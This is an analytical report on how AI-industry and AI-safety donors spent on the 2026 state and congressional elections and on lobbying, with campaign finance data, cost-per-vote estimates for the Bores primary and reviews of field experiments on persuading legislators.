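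The evidence for some of those methods is much weaker. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments, mostly on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero, because most voters already support a party by then. They also found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measure elections, where a party label doesn't settle the choice.

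Spending probably has the most effect in a contest between little-known candidates of the same party, such as a legislative primary or a California general election between two Democrats. It probably has less effect in the typical November race between a Democrat and a Republican, whether for a state legislature or for Congress.

### From a seat to a law

Research on *Citizens United* is divided on whether donors who elect friendlier legislators also get friendlier laws. *Did Citizens United Cause Democratic Backsliding?* (2024) summarizes earlier research as finding that the ruling made public policy more conservative and pro-business. But Cailin Slattery, Alisa Tazhitdinova and Sarah Robinson could not identify any significant effect on state tax rates, tax breaks for particular companies or tax revenue ten years after the ruling. Their paper, *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax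 Policy* (2023), compares states that had to drop their bans with states that had none.

Both findings could be right. Taxes pay for schools and roads, so even a sympathetic legislature may be unable to cut them by much, and companies disagree about which taxes to cut. Rules on labor or lawsuits may be easier to change. AI regulation resembles those rules more than taxes, since weakening it costs the state budget little. But AI regulation is more visible to voters than it was two years ago, and that attention makes it harder for legislators to quietly favor donors. The tax result is a good reason not to assume that donors who help candidates win will get the laws they want.

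A few seats also help a donor more in blocking a bill than in passing one. A California bill needs committee approval, 41 votes in the Assembly, 21 in the Senate and the governor's signature, and an opponent needs to stop it at only one of those points. A few new moderates on the right committee could weaken or kill an AI safety bill, whereas a few new supporters would still need dozens of colleagues to pass one. This favors the industry side when it is trying to prevent new rules, but it would favor the safety side if that side were trying to block a repeal of SB 53.

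Observers also disagree about how the money influences legislators. Roberts argues that AI PACs mostly support people who already agree with them: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." If so, the effect is limited to the seats where the money changed the winner. Ian Vandewalker of New York University's Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that policymakers in general may listen to a big spender and fear angering it. In that case, the influence could reach legislators whose races the industry spent nothing on. White argued similarly in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that super PACs will use their victories to threaten other candidates.

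Votes on AI bills in the 2027 sessions will be the first real evidence of where the new legislators stand on AI, because their campaigns offered little. Jenkins reported that the Tech Oversight Project had collected more than 175 AI-funded ads for state and federal candidates by August, and that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue, so many of the winners have made no public promise on it.

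### Tech money in California's 2026 races

The estimate of more than $20 million in AI money in state races covers spending only through August. By November, Silicon Valley companies and investors had spent at least $50 million in all, according to Wolffe. California Leads, the committee that Meta and Google launched with $10 million, spent $17 million on legislative candidates. Grow California, a new committee funded mainly by Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. Both supported moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones.

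Not all of this money comes from the AI industry. Larsen made his fortune in cryptocurrency, and he also launched You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million supporting Alex Bores in New York, WYSU reported. Larsen therefore supported the sponsor of an AI safety law in one state and business-friendly Democrats in another. The $17 million from California Leads is easier to classify as AI industry money, though Meta and Google have interests in Sacramento besides AI.

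Almost all the candidates the tech-backed super PACs favored won in November. At least nine business-backed Democrats are going to the Capitol. One of them, Fresno city council member Annalisa Perea, had support from a Meta-funded committee (Wolffe, 2026, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*). Dividing the $50 million by nine gives about $5.6 million per winner.

That is the price per winner. The price per seat changed must be higher, because some of the nine would have won without help. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) cites political analysts who say the super PACs mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. The spending could still have changed the result where the choice between two Democrats was open, which is the kind of contest in which money is most likely to matter. But where the only serious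 opponent was a Republican, the Democrat would almost certainly have won anyway.

District 67 is the strongest example of a seat where outside money may have changed the result. Briceño had endorsements from the state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders, and her campaign's polling in April put her solidly ahead of Pulido. The outside money started arriving that month. Two gambling businesses spent $500,000 to support her, about a twentieth of what interest groups spent on the other side. Pulido advanced from the primary and won the seat in November. Briceño told Wolffe that the spending against her had "absolutely" made the difference.

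A losing candidate has a reason to blame money, and her poll was internal and taken early, when many voters would not have known either name. Still, most races have no measurement from before the spending began, and a $9.8 million to $500,000 imbalance between two little-known Democrats is close to the conditions in which the research would predict a large effect.

The main example of heavy spending failing is Jackie Elward's victory in Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco. A super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting her Democratic opponent, a Marin County supervisor. Elward, a city council member with union support, made the spending a campaign issue and won. This was also a contest between two Democrats, so a large sum doesn't guarantee a win even in favorable conditions. Heavy spending can give voters a reason to oppose a candidate,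 especially when they already distrust the industry that pays for it.

A win rate based only on the November general election also overstates donors' success, because it leaves out candidates who lost in the primaries. According to KQED, tech investors and executives spent tens of millions of dollars on California's June primaries, in races at every level, and most of their preferred candidates lost.

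The money probably changed the winner in a few of the nine seats, though nobody can say exactly how many. If it changed three, the $50 million came to nearly $17 million per changed seat, three times the cost per winner. Changing three seats would still be more than tech donors achieved in the closest federal races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive federal races called by the morning after the election.

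### Texas, Illinois and the races for governor

Meta's spending elsewhere was much smaller. The Texas Tribune reported that a committee Meta backed spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, including races for comptroller and the Legislature. If the anonymous tracker's June total of $1.9 million for Meta's committees was complete, at most about $700,000 had gone to Illinois.

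Meta's $1.2 million across several Texas races is less than outside groups spent on the average California seat. The money could still matter in a low-turnout primary, but its value depends heavily on which candidates Meta supported. A company that supports incumbents with weak opponents can back many winners cheaply but have little effect on who wins. That may still satisfy the company, because legislators who would have won anyway can remember who helped them.

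The same problem applies to the 18 Republican legislative candidates whom Leading the Future endorsed in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. Zac Moffatt, one of the group's leaders, said it was proud to "champion legislators", which suggests that at least some already held office. Incumbents usually win, so a high success rate among the 18 would be weak evidence that Leading the Future influenced voters. Mississippi does not hold its next regular legislative elections until 2027, so an endorsement there could affect a November 2026 result only in a special election.

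The group put larger sums into two races for governor, an office that can veto AI bills. Its candidate in Kansas, state Senate president Ty Masterson, won the Republican primary in August. Masterson was already one of the state's most powerful politicians, with a statewide network and a record to run on. The money may have helped, but there is no comparable race without it to compare the result with.

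The Florida race is even less useful as a test of industry money. Byron Donalds, whom Public First also supported, was already the Republican frontrunner. Jenkins reported that he has signaled support for Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI bill of rights and has announced federal legislation to regulate data centers. Because both camps advertised for Donalds, his election result cannot show which of them will get the policies it wants. His decisions on state AI bills as governor would be a better test.

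## What spending bought in the 2026 congressional elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, more than a quarter of it on the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the June 23 primary effectively decided who would replace the retiring Jerry Nadler. The two camps also opposed each other more directly there than anywhere else, with one spending to defeat Alex Bores and the other to elect him.

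### The primary in New York's 12th district

Bores entered the race in October 2025, and Leading the Future named him its first target the next month. By mid-February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending its first $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). A week before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) put the totals at $7.6 million against Bores and more than $10 million from Public First's side.

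Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won the eight-way primary (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026), and Bores finished second. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan.

Sledge reports that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $21.3 million on the race, while WYSU reports more than $29 million for AI and tech groups in general. Most of the difference is spending by smaller committees, and the rest arises because two trackers report different amounts for Public First.

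| Spender | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against Bores | $8.2M |
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | For Bores | $13.2M in White's tracker, $15M in Transformer's |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3M |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | About $2M, by subtraction from Jenkins's total |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | $0.3M |

The safety side therefore spent $19 million to $21 million on Bores, and AI groups spent $27 million to $29 million on the race altogether. Sledge's total fits White's figure for Public First, while WYSU's total fits Transformer's figure.

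Safety groups outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but the race was less lopsided when money from outside the AI fight is included. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million to support Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's ads, that brought outside spending against Bores to about $18 million, nearly as much as the safety groups spent for him.

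AI groups spent $300 to $320 per ballot cast if turnout was about 90,000, as Eric Neyman, who writes about political giving for donors concerned about AI, expected before the race. Bores finished second, so at that turnout he would have received fewer than 45,000 votes, and the safety side would have spent at least $420 on each. If he got a quarter of the vote, as Neyman had expected, the cost was more than $840 per vote. Higher turnout would reduce these figures in proportion. Many of Bores's voters would have supported him without the ads, so each vote that the ads added cost more than the average.

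Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He had been policy director for Governor Kathy Hochul, who endorsed him, and most of the Democratic establishment, including Nadler, backed him. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* describes his main theme as restoring confidence in the Democratic Party, while Bores focused on reining in AI companies. Fortune noted that observers had expected Lasher to win, so his victory is weak evidence that Leading the Future's ads worked.

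The result may also make little difference to how the district's representative votes. If Lasher supports the AI safety bills that Bores would have supported, the district's votes on them will be the same as if Bores had won, despite the $8.2 million spent against him. Safety donors mainly lost a specialist who would have written bills and advised other Democrats on them. That loss matters, but much less than losing the seat to an opponent of regulation would have.

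### Neyman's estimate

On the day Bores entered the race, Neyman estimated that donating $85,000 to the campaign that day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. Later in 2025, the same increase would take $105,000. Neyman was quite unsure of the launch-day figure and gave a 50% chance that the true value was between $40,000 and $170,000.

The calculation depends on the chance that a small number of votes would decide the race. Neyman estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes, and assumed that each extra $300 of advertising would win one vote. An extra $300,000 would then win 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, which is about $190,000 per point.

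Two adjustments turned this into the published figures. Early fundraising helps a candidate win endorsements, so Neyman counted a launch-day dollar as worth 2.5 later ones and a dollar given during the rest of 2025 as worth two. He then raised the cost by about a tenth, because a better-funded Bores would probably attract more attacks from Leading the Future:

- Launch day: $190,000 ÷ 2.5 × 10/9 ≈ $85,000 per point
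- Later in 2025: $190,000 ÷ 2 × 10/9 ≈ $105,000 per point

The $300-per-vote figure is the weakest input. Neyman started from a poorly sourced rule of thumb, $100 per vote in a typical congressional primary, and tripled it because Manhattan is expensive and its candidates are well funded. He thought the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which would halve or double the final cost. The multipliers for early money came from conversations with political operatives, who have an interest in making early donations sound urgent, so he used the low end of their estimates.

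By April, the estimated cost of raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point had roughly quadrupled, to just under $350,000. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman estimated that a $3,500 donation would win about five votes, down from 12 in the October estimate, and would raise Bores's chance by a little over 0.01 percentage points. It was too late for a donation to signal early strength, and outside groups had spent so much that another ad made less difference. Neyman still raised the estimate of Bores's overall chance of winning from 20% to 30%.

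A donor also needs to know what a victory would be worth. Neyman guessed that wise rather than unwise decisions by the U.S. government would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by five percentage points. He attributed a tenth of that to Congress and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. Doubling the result to account for higher offices Bores might later hold gives a reduction in risk of 1 in 5,000. In December 2025, Neyman rated donations to Bores about 25 times as valuable as donations to standard AI safety charities, or around 10 times for donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover. Election results cannot test these judgments, and the comparison with charities depends on them as much as on the cost of votes.

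Bores's defeat is consistent with the estimate of his chances. Neyman named Lasher as the favorite from the beginning and thought Bores would probably lose. One loss is not enough to determine whether Bores had a 20% or a 5% chance of winning, or whether $85,000 was the right price for a point.

The race does show that such a price can be badly wrong for large sums. Neyman's October estimate allowed for about $2 million in spending by the industry's super PAC if Bores's fundraising drew it into the race. Leading the Future spent four times that, and the safety side spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. At $350,000 per point, the safety side's $19 million would have added 54 points to Bores's chances and made him a strong favorite. Either each additional million did much less than the one before, or the opposing money canceled most of the effect.

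Neyman had warned that his figure applied to small additional donations and that $8.5 million would not guarantee a win. He also guessed that super PAC money was about a quarter as effective as an early gift to the campaign, partly because it does less to attract endorsements. But gifts to a campaign were limited to $7,000, so a donor with $1 million to spend couldn't buy influence at the launch-day price.

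### South Carolina, Colorado and San Francisco

Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan. White estimated the AI money supporting her at nearly $4.1 million, including her primary runoff and the general election. Democrat Annie Andrews won after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline".

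The nickname suggests that AI money may have become a liability for Graham. But Democrats also won Republican-held Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas and Texas that night, and Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that they took control of Congress. Graham might have lost even without AI spending on either side of the data center debate.

The same national swing makes it hard to credit the safety side for its win in Colorado's 8th district, where Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated Republican Gabe Evans. Public First's network spent $600,000 opposing Evans, but Republican incumbents were losing much safer seats that year. You Can Push Back had also spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. That money could have helped him win the nomination, which a national swing toward Democrats cannot explain.

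Scott Wiener's election to Congress probably matters more for AI policy than either result. Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 and an earlier, stricter bill that California's governor vetoed. He won the seat of Nancy Pelosi, the retiring former House speaker, by defeating Connie Chan, a city supervisor Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

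Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, counted at least $18 million in spending for Wiener and $5 million for Chan. Those totals include all donors, so they do not measure how much AI safety donors gave. As the headline indicates, Wiener also had experience and a head start, which probably attracted money as well as votes.

Neyman had recommended Wiener as the second-best opportunity, rating a launch-day donation about 75% as good as one to Bores. The main drawback was that Pelosi had not yet decided whether to retire. Neyman initially gave Wiener about a 30% chance of winning and Bores 20%, which implied an average of 0.5 wins between them, and one of the two won. That is too little evidence to call the forecasts too pessimistic, especially since Pelosi's retirement removed Wiener's largest obstacle.

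### Safe seats, close races and crypto money

Few of the 68 seats in White's count tested whether AI money can change a result. Sledge found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on the Bores race, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Five percent of the roughly $64 million the networks eventually reported would be about $3 million, though late spending may have raised the share somewhat. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on general elections, mostly on safe seats.

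Several widely quoted figures combine AI money with cryptocurrency money, which is a much larger sum. White's $250 million total for the midterms includes both, as does the $74.7 million she found the two industries' super PACs spent on the losing side of competitive races. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million of that $74.7 million on the Ohio Senate election, which Democrat Sherrod Brown won. The other races account for less than $11 million, some of which is also crypto money.

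You Can Push Back is hard to put in either category. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) calls it crypto-aligned. White says it focuses mainly on AI regulation, and Brown and colleagues add that its founder, Chris Larsen, is an investor in Anthropic. Its spending on Bores and Rutinel is more consistent with the safety side than with a crypto campaign.

White listed 12 competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. Nine of them had attracted AI money.

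| Race | AI money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1M to $4.8M for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1M for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
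| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), including an Alliance for a Better Future ad | Marshall lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques won the primary and lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout won the primary and lost in November |
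| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Colorado 8th district | You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary. Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Rutinel won |

AI groups were on the losing side in six of the nine contests, on the winning side in two, and on both sides in North Carolina. But they spent only about $10 million in total, much of it on primaries. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group separate from the two main networks, spent about $2 million on four of the six losses. All six losing candidates were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. A group that favored Democrats in the same contests would have had an excellent record even if its ads had no effect.

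Win rates across all races, by contrast, overstate the spenders' success, because they give a small sum spent on a safe incumbent the same weight as the Bores race. On election night, White reported in *Election results* that crypto and AI spenders had got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats where they spent on primaries this cycle, or 91%. Yet 28% of the money had gone to losing sides, because the primaries they lost were the expensive ones.

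A group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning should expect 38 winners even if its support changes no results. White calls this strategy "back the winners" and traces it to the crypto industry. Of 39 candidates a crypto advocacy group endorsed in 2024, 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning and 32 were incumbents. Fortune reported that AI groups also usually support incumbents, which made the Bores race an exception.

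### Whether the money failed

Judged by wins in hard races, neither camp got much for its money. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either camp lost, including Public First's candidate in Alabama. The safety side spent more on Bores than on anyone else, and he also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the election, Public First nonetheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported.

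Leading the Future may have campaigned against Bores to discourage other politicians from opposing the AI industry. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* described one interpretation, that the industry wanted to make an example of anyone who opposed it. Neyman argued in April that the group had chosen an underdog so that it could take credit for a defeat that was likely anyway, and that other politicians would then avoid AI safety for fear of the same treatment. Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter legislators from regulating the industry.

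There is little direct evidence for this effect. Neyman's contacts in Washington told him that people were advising members of Congress against taking positions in favor of AI safety. This account is secondhand and dates from before the safety side had spent most of its money. A legislator looking at the whole race would see $8.2 million in attacks and at least $19 million in support. Fortune likewise wrote that politicians can see from Public First's spending that leading the push for regulation brings help as well as enemies.

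The other results also give politicians less reason to be afraid. Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, is going to Congress. Lasher campaigned on AI safety and won, in a race where Leading the Future was attacking one of his rivals for doing the same. The precedent for the strategy has weakened too. Crypto groups helped defeat Brown in 2024 but failed to stop his return in 2026 despite spending more than $64 million, and White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear them. Still, attack ads can deter even politicians who expect to win. A state legislator without a group like Public First behind them may decide that an AI bill isn't worth months of attacks.

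The attacks almost certainly drew more attention to AI as an issue, which was not in Leading the Future's interest. Neyman had expected Bores to say little about AI, because few voters cared about it. After the group named him as a target, Bores talked about it constantly and received national coverage that is very unusual for a House candidate. Neyman concluded that the attacks had improved his chances. Their effect outside Manhattan is less clear, because anger over data centers was growing across the country for other reasons. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, quoted by Sledge, thinks the companies underestimated that anger.

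The most plausible explanation for the spending on safe seats is that the industry wanted access to lawmakers, which may also explain Meta's support of incumbents in the states. If so, the spending was more successful, since most of the candidates it supported in those seats won. But Leading the Future spent far more to support Republicans, who will be in the minority in the next Congress, than to support Democrats. Members of the minority have much less control over which AI bills reach a vote, so the election made much of the access the group paid for less valuable.

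## Lobbying state legislatures, Congress and federal agencies

Groups whose candidates lost in 2026 can still lobby the people who won. After the election, legislators and their staff determine most of what an AI law requires by choosing its wording, and they decide whether it gets a vote.

### What a lobbying campaign pays for

A group campaigning for a new law usually starts by paying lawyers and policy specialists to draft a bill, then looks for a legislator to introduce it. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that brings companies and state legislators together, offers the fullest version of this service. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) describes how ALEC supplies finished bills, answers legislators' research questions and provides expert witnesses for hearings. Companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong, while legislators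 paid $50.

The bill then needs a committee hearing and witnesses. *Exploiting Information Power*, a teaching chapter from Princeton, summarizes sociologist Paul Burstein's study of 60 randomly chosen policy proposals in Congress. Only 27 got a hearing. Supporters put much of their effort into showing that the problem was important, but those arguments did not predict whether a proposal became law. Arguments that the solution would work did, as did the amount of evidence. This may be because stronger proposals attract better evidence. Still, an AI safety group may gain more from an engineer who can explain how a testing requirement would work than from another witness on the dangers of AI.

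Most of the daily work is meetings, usually with staff. In some of these meetings, lobbyists don't ask for anything. Varun Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that offering to answer technical questions builds trust because the lobbyist is not asking for a vote. A group can also organize a coalition letter, which costs little and shows a legislator who else supports the bill.

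Getting constituents to call takes more work. For a 2011 campaign on a school bullying bill in Michigan, a consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and connected those who agreed to help directly to their legislator, according to Bergan (2015).

Lobbying continues after the legislature votes. A governor may veto the bill or ask for changes, and the agency that enforces it may have to settle definitions and deadlines. A group that stops paying its lobbyist after the final vote leaves its opponents to influence those decisions.

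### What each side spends

Six companies with large interests in AI spent about $18.7 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One, a group that works on money in politics.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
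| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

At that rate they would spend about $75 million in a year, roughly what Leading the Future's super PAC had raised for the whole election cycle. Spending stayed high in the third quarter. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent another $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company.

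These totals cover the companies' lobbying on every subject, from taxes to privacy. Federal forms list the subjects but not the amount spent on each. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025.

Dedicated safety groups spend far less. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, an amount Meta now spends about every five days. The gap is smaller if Anthropic counts toward the safety side. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It spent about $3.6 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. But Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*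 (2026) lists export controls and cybersecurity alongside safety standards among Anthropic's main lobbying subjects, so only part of that money supported safety rules.

In 2025, 3,570 federal lobbyists reported working on AI at least once. They made up 26% of the 13,699 registered that year, up from 11% in 2022. These figures come from *Generative Influence*, a Public Citizen report by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), which searched House lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centers. The count doesn't show how many of these lobbyists specialize in AI.

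Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings in the same report. The other 18% involved unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind, so AI safety groups' share must be much smaller.

Official filings also miss some lobbying. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* explains that federal law generally doesn't count people as lobbyists for a client if lobbying takes up less than 20% of their work for that client over three months. A chief executive or scientist who lobbies Congress a few times a year can therefore be left out of the filings.

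Companies report state lobbying separately, to the secretary of state in California and the ethics and lobbying commission in New York, and the federal figures leave it out. Totaling AI lobbying in Sacramento and Albany would require matching clients across the two states' systems, then separating AI from the other issues technology companies lobby on there. The federal filings therefore can't show whether the industry spends more on lobbying state governments or the federal government.

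### Working conditions in Sacramento, Albany and Washington

A legislator's staff, calendar and workload affect how much an outside group can accomplish. The bill figures below are approximate and cover recent two-year sessions.

| | Congress | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 535 | 120 | 213 |
| Residents per lower-house member | 760,000 | 490,000 | 135,000 |
| Usual session | All year, with breaks | January to August or mid-September | January to early June |
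| Bills that become law | 1% to 2% | About 40% | Under 10% |

California's rate is high partly because its rules limit how many bills each legislator may introduce. New York's is low partly because legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers. Congress passes many proposals inside large spending or defense bills, so its rate understates the chance that a proposal becomes law. Even so, a group with a willing sponsor has a much better chance of getting a standalone bill enacted in Sacramento than in Washington.

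Lobbying in New York can still be useful after the legislature passes a bill, because the governor can act on it months later and often negotiates changes first, as happened with the RAISE Act. A group lobbying in Albany therefore needs money for the second half of the year, when the legislature is usually out of session.

Washington has about 26 registered lobbyists for each member of Congress, including nearly seven who work on AI. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members. *America's Crowded Statehouses* found that the average interest group hires markedly more state lobbyists than it did in the late 1980s, and linked the change partly to term limits. California limits legislators' terms, but New York and Congress do not.

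A House member may hire up to 18 permanent staff and can use committee experts. California and New York have full-time legislatures with professional staff. Many other states have part-time legislators with little help, which gives groups with ready-made bills an advantage.

Hertel-Fernandez tested this idea with leaked documents from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) and a survey of state legislators, both from 1995. ALEC's bills were more likely to become law in states where legislators spent less time on policy and had fewer resources. Within legislatures, conservatives and junior members without leadership posts were more likely to sponsor ALEC's bills. The link between legislative resources and ALEC's success is a correlation, and states with part-time legislatures may differ in other ways that help business.

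In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted bills from the proposals. This enactment rate of about 15% is similar to the 14% that ALEC itself claimed in 2009 (115 of 826 bills).

For AI, the finding matters most outside California and New York. A safety group could offer part-time legislators a bill based on SB 53 and someone to answer technical questions for much less than the cost of a campaign in a large state. But ALEC also had legislators as members and companies that paid for regular meetings, so a group that only emails a draft to legislators in all 50 states should expect less success. Industry groups can also distribute their own drafts this way.

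### Experiments on persuasion

Most research on lobbying can't separate cause from effect, because lobbyists choose whom to approach. If they mostly visit friendly legislators, those legislators would have voted their way anyway. A few researchers have solved this by choosing at random which legislators a campaign contacts.

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked with a coalition for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire to test whether emails from supporters affect legislators' votes. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023) describes how Bergan divided 120 state legislators at random into two groups and had supporters email only one. The contacted legislators received about three emails each, and support rose by about 20 percentage points on two key votes. *Exploiting Information Power* notes that procedural votes did not change and that members of a less professional legislature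 may be unusually sensitive to such messages.

Bergan and Richard Cole then ran the Michigan bullying experiment with 148 legislators. Constituents called some of them, with a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, and did not call the rest. The calls raised support for the bill by 11 to 12 percentage points. More calls did not increase the effect, perhaps because state legislators hear so little about most bills that even a few calls stand out.

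Three emails have considerable influence in New Hampshire, where a state representative has only about 3,000 constituents. Emails from the same share of constituents would number about 135 for a New York Assembly member, 490 for a California Assembly member and 760 for a U.S. House member. Federal offices also already receive far more mail.

Both bills concerned issues that attracted little attention. Bergan expects constituent contacts to have less effect on prominent, polarized issues, and much of AI policy is now both. Contacts might still work for an amendment on incident reporting that few voters have heard of. They would probably matter much less in a vote on overriding state AI laws, where legislators already hear from both sides.

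Professional lobbyists did worse in four experiments reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023). A volunteer advocate for veterans, a college's in-house lobbyist and the president of a trade association each gave randomly chosen legislators policy information about real bills or budget items. The first experiment measured whether legislators cosponsored the bills, and the others measured whether they tweeted support.

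| Legislature and date | Legislators | Lobbyist | Support without the information | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern, March 2016 | 81 | Volunteer advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Northeastern, May 2016 | 210 | College lobbyist | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Northeastern, January 2017 | 206 | College lobbyist | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Northeastern, March 2018 | 196 | Trade association president | 0% | 0% |

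None of the differences was statistically significant. The result held in both a southern legislature with few staff and a northeastern one with high salaries and year-round sessions. The northeastern legislature is a better guide to the New York and California legislatures.

The first experiment is the most informative, because the advocate met 22 of 24 assigned legislators in person. Even so, its margin of error does not rule out a gain of about three points. The tweet experiments are weaker evidence because legislators almost never tweeted about these programs, and none did in the last experiment. A modest change in private opinion would not have shown up in their tweets.

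In the southern legislature, a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same information to other legislators, whose support reached 26.7%. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists, but by chance two popular bills had ended up disproportionately in the staffer's group. After the researchers adjusted for that, the gain fell to four points, with a margin of error that included zero. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the sensible idea that a safety group should brief committee staff instead of members.

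The lobbyists also approached legislators after most of the drafting was over, and the northeastern experiments left out party leaders. The results are therefore evidence against paying someone to send fact sheets to every member shortly before a vote. They provide little evidence about helping a sponsor write a bill or persuading a committee chair to hear it, where the researchers think lobbying may matter more. The experiments also tested only one or two contacts, whereas an established lobbyist may have known a legislator for years.

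Information about voters may persuade legislators more than information about policy. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans on the governor's spending proposals and gave half the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators became much more likely to vote with their constituents, according to an abstract that Washington Monthly reprinted. An AI safety group could do the same cheaply in a state where its bill is popular. Sharing survey results would help less if legislators already knew what their voters think, and it could backfire in districts where the bill is unpopular.

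### Whether donors get better access

A lobbyist first has to get a meeting. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors get better meetings than other constituents. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 House offices, all from one party, asking each to meet about a dozen of its local members. All the members had given to political campaigns, but the emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices called them "local campaign donors", while the emails to the rest called them "local constituents".

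| Most senior person who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or member | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staffer or member | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were about five times as likely to meet the member or the chief of staff, based on only 11 meetings, eight among the 64 offices told about donors and three among the other 127. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Donors were not significantly more likely to get a meeting of any kind.

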